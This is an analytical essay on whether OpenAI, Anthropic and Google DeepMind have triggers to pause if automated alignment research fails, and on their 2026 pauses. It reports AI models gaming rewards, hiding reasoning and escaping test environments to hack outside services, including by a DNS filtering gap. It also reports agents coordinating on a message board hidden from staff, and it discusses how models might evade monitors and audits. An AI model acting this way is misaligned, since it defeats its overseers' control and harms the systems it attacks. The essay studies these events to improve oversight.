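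A rule like this could cover one failure of automated alignment research without mentioning it. If agents and people found no way to show that a model was safe, they would have no documentation, and the run would have to stop. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI behaves in new ways at each level of ability. Whether the rule would stop a run in practice therefore depends largely on how weak a document OpenAI would accept in the meantime.

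In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. Models must now pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. These reviews are a natural place to ask both whether a model passed its tests and whether the alignment research behind it is reliable.

The most complete trigger in OpenAI's plans concerns internet access. Frontier training runs have no connection to the internet, and if a monitor detects that a model has reached it, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. For internet access, OpenAI has settled the trigger, the evidence and the action in advance, so no manager has to weigh them against a launch date. This is possible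 because a network connection is easy to observe, but nobody can yet detect a mistaken alignment study in the same way.

### Anthropic's original promise to pause

Anthropic's policy began with a much stronger promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of model ability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

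Anthropic adjusted the details of its policy several times. In 2024 it completed one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it later extended the limit to six months because, according to its page of policy updates, the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. These changes were reasonable and Anthropic disclosed them, but they show that a company can learn a lot about its own rules only by trying to follow them.

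Anthropic's old policy contained something close to a stopping condition for alignment. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research work, Anthropic had to identify the most relevant risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. If it couldn't, the general promise to pause would apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but wrote that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway.

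Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no unconditional promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who pressed for the change, also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement of its own models.

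Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement for a strong argument that models lack dangerous goals is one of its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still publishes its own risk assessment, but a weak assessment no longer obliges it to stop, except in the situations described below.

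Some critics complained that Anthropic's staff had for years described the old policy as binding. The complaint had some basis, since in October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. But Anthropic had always intended to revise the policy as it learned more. It could do so with its own board's approval, so the policy could bind the company only until the next revision.

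In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He says Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. This fairly describes the ordinary process, although outside reviewers are now involved in some cases.

### What counts as double the rate of progress

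Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and seems to have still been in force in early December. Its most relevant threshold is for automated research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had sped up dramatically, probably because of automation.

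"Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities progressing at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

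Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the overall pace. Even on the generous assumption that it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year while computing power still tripled, for a combined gain of 27. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress would be only one and a half times as fast as before. Doubling the pace would take a combined gain of 81. With the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which means improving three times as fast as before. That is the top of the range Cotra gave for a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace.

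### Why Anthropic redefined the threshold twice

In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities.

Under the July revision, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if good ideas were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed to half its former pace without AI's help. By keeping the pace level, AI would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the field would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might go on cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,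 and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both changes ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner, though they also fit its stated purpose. Counting expected progress has the opposite effect, since it tends to make Anthropic cross the threshold sooner. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

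After the July change, heavy reliance on automated alignment research could fall below the threshold. In the example of level progress, half the pace would depend on AI agents, and people might be relying on those agents for most of their evidence about safety. Undetected errors would matter in that situation, but it would not meet the threshold unless the agents could also replace the whole research staff. The threshold measures how fast AI is improving, and no threshold in the policy measures how much of the safety research people can still check.

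### When Anthropic promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
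| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
| At least one close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |
| Too little information to tell | A decision on its best judgement |

Most people worry about the third situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would then "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added this point in version 3.1 to make clear that it remained free to pause when it saw fit, but this only preserves an option that any company already has.

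Each promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough. Because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, the promises will seldom apply, even if the facts would justify applying them.

If Anthropic paused while in the lead, it could resume once it had made a strong case for safety. It could also resume once a rival had caught up, even if its own model had become no safer. This follows from Anthropic's view that stopping while others continue achieves little, but the pause would protect people only as long as the lead lasted. For example, a company with a four-month lead that discovered a serious flaw in its alignment research would have four months to fix it, even if the work needed longer.

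In a third scenario in the appendix, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard. Anthropic would make a significant effort to copy the safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but would not necessarily delay anything.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own experts write it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must both approve the decision if a major reason for it is the argument that the industry's models pose a high risk but Anthropic's own add little to it.

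Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can assess the evidence but have no say over what Anthropic does in response. If a reviewer found the alignment research behind a report unreliable, Anthropic could publish the finding and carry on.

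In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic notes that by the time models reach the threshold, they might be responsible for much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment. It says developers should then apply very high standards and consider carefully whether the models have manipulated key evidence. This is the closest the policy comes to addressing the failure of automated alignment research, but it is only a recommendation, and it concerns sabotage rather than mistakes by an honest agent.

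AI already has some part in these assessments. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. This review offers weak protection against mistakes that the model is inclined to make.

Failure conditions could also go into the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic (2026) maintains alongside the policy. In October, Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal, which was to ensure that training followed Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic had met much of the goal and had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. It had stopped routine checks on a sample of training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed.

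In its roadmap, Anthropic set goals with target dates for security, safeguards and policy. For alignment, it promised only to keep its public constitution up to date while it considered which goals would be most useful. It also said its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A target for how many planted errors its reviewers should catch would be a good replacement for the retired alignment goal.

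### "We would stop"

Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He believes people can build AI safely, but adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is the only place where the leader of one of these companies says the company would stop if safety proved impossible. As a fallback plan, it specifies little beyond stopping. The trigger is a change of mind about whether safe AI is possible, and Amodei names no observation that would cause it. The trigger is also extreme, since automated alignment research could fail badly without convincing anyone that safe AI is impossible.

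In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with help from AI, and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research nebulous. If Lifland is right, a company could continue to believe, with good reason, that safe AI is possible while moving much too fast to achieve it.

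Amodei's essay also introduces a delay that has no trigger. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The rule does not cover alignment research, so alignment agents could use the newest model two weeks before capabilities agents do.

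The delay would have a small effect. If a new frontier model arrived every 60 days, capabilities researchers would spend about a quarter of the time using the previous one, which would still be very good. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate, and he is right if the aim is to defend against runaway progress. But a delay that applies every time has one advantage over the conditional promises, because it can start without anyone having to admit that something is wrong.

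Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This ties a delay to progress on safety, but it applies to only one model and doesn't specify how much progress would satisfy the company.

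### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design as the other two policies. According to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. *All the labs AI safety plans* finds that in the 2025 versions, all three companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if they found any.

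The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels for models that substantially accelerate AI progress or could automate the work of the company's research teams. These levels are again based on a model's abilities. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and it has extended this review to large internal deployments. The extension is valuable because automated alignment research is itself an internal deployment.

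The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind expects automated monitoring of a model's reasoning to be enough until the model can use its reasoning to evade the monitor. After that, other safeguards may be necessary, but the company has not yet settled on any and describes their development as a matter for further research.

Google DeepMind's longer research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), prepares more directly for alignment to fail, with two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people oversee AI. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it can do little harm even if the training did not work. The second line is a backup if a single model is misaligned, but it helps less if the alignment research as a whole is unsound, because that research also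 supplies the evidence that the monitoring works.

Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has recently suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in.

### Whether any trigger is the failure of the research itself

A defender of these policies could answer that they don't need a separate trigger for failed alignment research, because at each threshold a developer already has to show in a safety case that its model is safe enough. On this view, if the research has failed, the developer won't be able to show this, and the ordinary rules will hold the model back.

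A promise to stop works when people know they have failed. It also works fairly well when research falls behind, provided the developer does not lower its standard to meet the deadline. The weak point is that Anthropic's promise is now conditional and OpenAI's is unfinished.

The answer does not work for undetected errors, because the safety case would still look convincing. Catching these errors requires a trigger based on how reliable the research process is, and none of the three companies appears to have one. None has a trigger for neglect either, although that would be the easiest to write.

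The table compares the main rules and promises. "Not stated" means that the company has left that part open.

| Rule or promise | Trigger | Evidence | Decision-maker | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2023) | A four-year deadline | The team's own measures of progress | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, self-improvement rule (2025) | Fully automated AI research, or a fivefold speed-up for several months | Tests of ability and the pace of progress | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Halt further development | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
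| OpenAI, Pachocki's essay (2026) | Too little confidence in safety | Monitoring and tests, with no set level | Not stated | Withhold further scaling | Greater confidence, with no set level |
| OpenAI, proposed safety documentation (2026) | No adequate documentation for a frontier training run | The documentation | Framework still in preparation | The run does not continue | Adequate documentation |
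| Anthropic, original policy (2023 to early 2026) | Models about to reach the next level without matching safeguards | Tests of ability | Company leadership | Pause development and deployment | Safeguards in place |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A highly capable model, together with a clear lead or strong safety measures at every close rival | Risk Reports and information about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay as needed | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the other case, matching rivals' safety |
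| Anthropic, Amodei's essay (2026) | Loss of belief that safe AI is possible | Not stated | "We" | Stop | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, framework (2025) | A model reaches a critical level of ability | Tests of ability and a safety case | Internal governance bodies | Add safeguards and review before deployment | An acceptable safety case |

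## Retraining, restricting and pausing in practice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discarded flawed training, limited how their own staff could use new models, and paused some work. Retraining may waste only a few days of computing, while a long pause can use up much of a company's lead.

### Bumpers

In the 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball heading for the pins. For a developer that can't reliably align a model on the first attempt, the bumpers are many largely independent ways to notice that the model has turned out badly.

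The developer starts with a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points, staff audit the model, for example by inspecting its internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour, or prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause by reading training logs, examining the data and testing earlier saved versions of the model. They then rewind the training to a point before the problem arose, change whatever seems to have caused it, and try again. Once a model passes, the developer deploys it gradually and monitors it, and can send it back for another attempt if a problem appears.

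Bowman favours this approach because researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. The approach relies on the claim that if a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique would reveal this first, and it largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. To get past half a dozen good audits, a model of roughly human ability would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from tests.

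Some of those obstacles are lower now than when Bowman wrote. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, and their written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Developers therefore have to rely more on inspecting models' internal activity.

Unlike most plans, Bowman's includes a condition for abandoning it. If attempts repeatedly fail in consistent ways, the developer should "change plans" and explain as well as it can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Bowman doesn't specify how many failures are enough or what the new plan would be. He expects bumpers to become less dependable for models far more capable than people, and hopes that automated alignment researchers will have provided more options by then. Bumpers could therefore help a developer obtain a trustworthy automated researcher, but they can't replace automated researchers if those aren't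 good enough.

### How much a passed audit is worth

An invented example shows how far to trust a model that passes. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, audits catch 90% of those, and aligned models always pass. Of 100 attempts, 50 produce aligned models that pass, 45 produce misaligned models that fail, and five produce misaligned models that pass. The share of passing models that are misaligned is

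5 / (50 + 5) ≈ 9%

If the audits stay equally good, this figure is the same whether a model passes on the first attempt or the tenth. But suppose repeated attempts cut the catch rate to 50%. Then 25 misaligned models pass for every 50 aligned ones, and the share becomes

25 / (50 + 25) ≈ 33%

The catch rate can fall because the developer keeps changing the training until the warning signs disappear. A change may remove the problem or only the part that the audits can detect. Bowman acknowledges this and thinks the damage depends on the quality and variety of the audits. A developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods might plausibly retrain and audit again thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be too many.

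The result also depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place.

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Passing models that are misaligned, if audits catch 90% | Passing models that are misaligned, if audits catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |

A developer can't know which row describes its own training, but it can learn something from failed audits. If audits catch 90% of misaligned models, five failures in a row would happen about 2% of the time if half of training attempts produced misaligned models, and about 35% of the time if nine in ten did. Five failures in a row would therefore be strong evidence for the bottom row, where even a model that passed would have nearly an even chance of being misaligned. A developer could use this reasoning to set a limit in advance, such as changing plans after five consecutive failures.

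A developer could also reserve one or two audits for the model it intends to deploy, so that repeated use on earlier attempts doesn't make them less reliable. Bowman also proposes having researchers who know all the audits try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the audits need work, but the developer learns less if they fail, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

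### Rewinding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used this kind of retraining in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments (the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) and resumed from an earlier version.

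The problems affected more than one model. By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own chain of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and it required repaired environments to pass a new review before they were used in training again.

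Even then, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use. Bumpers fail in the same way if staff ignore audit findings. In the example above, if staff dismissed one in five correct warnings, the effective catch rate would fall from 90% to 72%, and about 22% of passing models would be misaligned instead of 9%.

Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. To study the connection, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training and several released Anthropic models did not misbehave as much. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce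 this behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause of the incidents.

### Restricting a model's use

A developer that restricts a finished model loses some of the work the model could have done, which is usually a bigger loss than repeating a few days of training. OpenAI restricted a finished model before its better-known pauses. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had begun limited use of a model built to work on problems for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

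This is one of the best precedents for a response to failed alignment research, because it was prompted partly by the discovery that the safety tests had missed something. It resembles the planted-error condition, except that the errors arose naturally. But staff could see the model misbehaving, whereas they might not have noticed a mistaken conclusion in a safety study.

CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, "limiting its use" while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Internal restrictions matter for automated alignment research because most of that research takes place inside the company before the model's public release.

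A developer could instead let its agents keep working but require human approval for some research decisions. Developers may need this restriction soon. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its work, and that people might struggle to understand and control those processes. In that situation, Anthropic's policy is to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Requiring human approval would be more restrictive because the work would wait until someone approved it.

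The difficulty is choosing which of the agents' decisions need human approval. If agents made 1,000 such decisions a day and each took a person 15 minutes to consider properly, the developer would need about 31 people reviewing them full time. It would probably do better to require approval only for a few decisions with large consequences, though the approvers would still have to understand them. These might include adopting a new measure of alignment, counting a study as evidence in a safety assessment, or starting a training run.

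Anthropic's two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research is a milder restriction. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait ends on schedule whatever the safety tests show. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's rate of progress. Anthropic could strengthen the rule by ending the wait only after reviewers complete a fixed set of checks.

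The exemption for alignment research means that a new model could begin contributing to that research when people know least about the model, which would be risky if it were scheming. A developer could reduce the risk by treating the model's research from those two weeks as provisional and leaving it out of any safety assessment until the checks were complete.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

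OpenAI responded by first stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work to decide whether it could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

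It isn't clear which event set off the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, which played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the misalignment alone would have led to the pause, because the attack, the dangerous new ability and the signs of misalignment were all present within weeks.

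Alignment research continued. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when moving to its new, more secure environments, and it kept doing smaller training runs so that staff could study the models' behaviour. This is a sensible way to run a pause, because it slows the work that creates the danger without stopping the work that might reduce it.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though this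 varies.

The 30-minute rule is useful because it makes uncertainty lead to a pause. Alignment research could have a similar rule on a longer timescale. For example, if someone raised a serious doubt about a study, reviewers might have two weeks to resolve it. If they couldn't, the developer would have to remove the study from its safety assessment.

OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest run. This is close to a stopping condition for failed alignment research, because the run would stay on hold if researchers couldn't produce the evidence. But OpenAI didn't say how much evidence it would need, and TechSpot noted that the company never said when the slowdown had begun or when it would end.

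### OpenAI's second pause

About a month after that announcement, on 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the limited access to a configuration error. The model used this access to reach a public chatbot.

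This pause was broader than the one in August. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the most capable models. It must have interrupted some alignment research, because researchers need to evaluate those models to learn whether they are aligned. A developer planning a pause has to decide how much safety work to interrupt in order to stop more of the dangerous work.

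TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. A plan with a clear trigger and a prompt decision can still fail if the equipment for carrying out the decision doesn't work. Developers should test the way they stop a model as regularly as they test the model itself.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It announced the restart on 23 October, about a month after a model had reached the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should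 have been isolated.

Using AI to find security holes makes sense because people can confirm the holes it reports. But failing to find more holes is weaker evidence that none remain, particularly if the models might not report everything they find. If OpenAI had paused because its agents' safety research was unreliable, it would have needed a basis other than that research for deciding to restart.

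### Anthropic's partial pause in August

Anthropic paused some work that summer too, though it didn't announce this until 31 August. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look for similar incidents, and it found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A mistake in another organization's test environment had given them internet access. AISI then reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test.

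Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring.

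Outsiders had little idea that this was happening. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Some of its training environments were probably suspended at the time. That would not contradict the statement, because Anthropic had not paused development as a whole, but it shows how hard it is to judge a company's caution from its public statements.

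Anthropic's account of the causes is more relevant to alignment. Its early investigation found that the models had used motivated reasoning to keep believing their surroundings were simulated despite evidence to the contrary, and that they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later described biased reasoning as a recurring issue across its three incidents and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

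Most training restarted before any of these investigations was complete. Anthropic had added monitoring and containment by then, but it was still working out why its models had behaved as they did. Restarting may have been a reasonable risk, since good containment can limit the harm from a misaligned model. But work resumed mainly because Anthropic could control the models better, not because it had found that the alignment problem was gone.

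Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but criticized "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The events of August support his criticism, since the companies faced similar incidents but paused different things for different lengths of time and told the public on different dates.

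### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, and news reports differed on whether it applied to training or release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. CyberScoop described a six-week delay in releasing the latest model.

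Amodei's essay describes two separate measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. He doesn't say how long that pause will last.

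Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. This is the only one of the companies' training pauses that began because a developer thought its alignment work wasn't good enough yet, without being prompted by an incident such as an escape or an attack.

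Alignment research continued and gained staff. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were now moving. People who have spent years on capabilities may need longer than six weeks to become good alignment researchers, but they could help with security sooner.

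Amodei doesn't say how much progress by January would be enough to resume. By contrast, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work earlier in the year, each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Similar criteria for the next model would let outsiders see whether Anthropic had met its own standard.

One reader of the announcement wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that such a deception would be so serious that somebody would probably expose it. Neither reader can be sure from the outside, but the evaluators Anthropic now hosts, who have access similar to an employee's, could check whether the company had scheduled a pretraining run for November.

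A company that postpones pretraining can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning and use them as research agents. A six-week delay is still significant, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out. A company with a three-month lead would be giving up half of it.

The table describes each pause using the five parts of a fallback plan. It includes Anthropic's April freeze, which required less sacrifice than the other pauses but had the clearest condition for resuming.

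| Pause | Trigger | Evidence | Decision-maker | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Faults in training environments outpaced its checks | Automated monitors and internal reviews | Anthropic | Froze changes to the environments for about a month | Faulty environments had to pass a new review after repair |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, Astra's abilities and concerns about alignment | Investigation of the attack, and tests of Astra | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held the largest run | Secure environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
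| Anthropic, August 2026 | Unauthorized access to real systems during tests | Records of its own tests, and AISI's report | Anthropic | Suspended riskier environments for several weeks, and some tests | New monitoring, with manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | OpenAI's investigation of the incident | OpenAI | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training without internet access, and attacks on the defences by its own models |
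| Anthropic, November 2026 | Alignment and security below the standard it wanted for the next model | Its own judgement | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Satisfactory progress, reviewed in January |

### Whether they would stop over failed research

These cases show that AI companies sometimes slow down while their rivals keep going, contrary to the simplest cynical view. OpenAI held back its largest run while it was preparing to go public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. The companies have also gained some practice in stopping work and restarting it piece by piece.

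But a security incident is an unusually easy reason to stop. People can identify the system that a model broke into, and the victim may complain in public. Engineers also know roughly what to do next, which is to fix the vulnerability, attack the new defences and restart when the attacks fail. If a developer learned that its reviewers had missed half the serious errors in its agents' alignment studies, it would have no victim and no specific vulnerability to fix. Staff might argue for months about how much of the research they could still trust.

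In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's position, which he describes as a belief that companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level through excellent operations and moderate caution. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The summer's pauses fit the belief he describes, because each ended once the company had improved its operations. They are little evidence of what a company would do if its operations were excellent and its alignment methods still didn't work.

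A developer in that position could also argue for carrying on because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or because monitoring and containment would stop them if they tried. It might need evidence that several of these defences had failed at once before it felt justified in halting. This is a reasonable response to a single bad result, since developers use several defences in case one fails. But this reasoning becomes dangerous when the same agents have produced the evidence for all of the defences.

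The length of a pause would also be harder to settle. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last depends on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Market pressure favors a shorter pause, but the harder alignment is to verify, the longer a company has to pause to do it properly and the more the pause costs.

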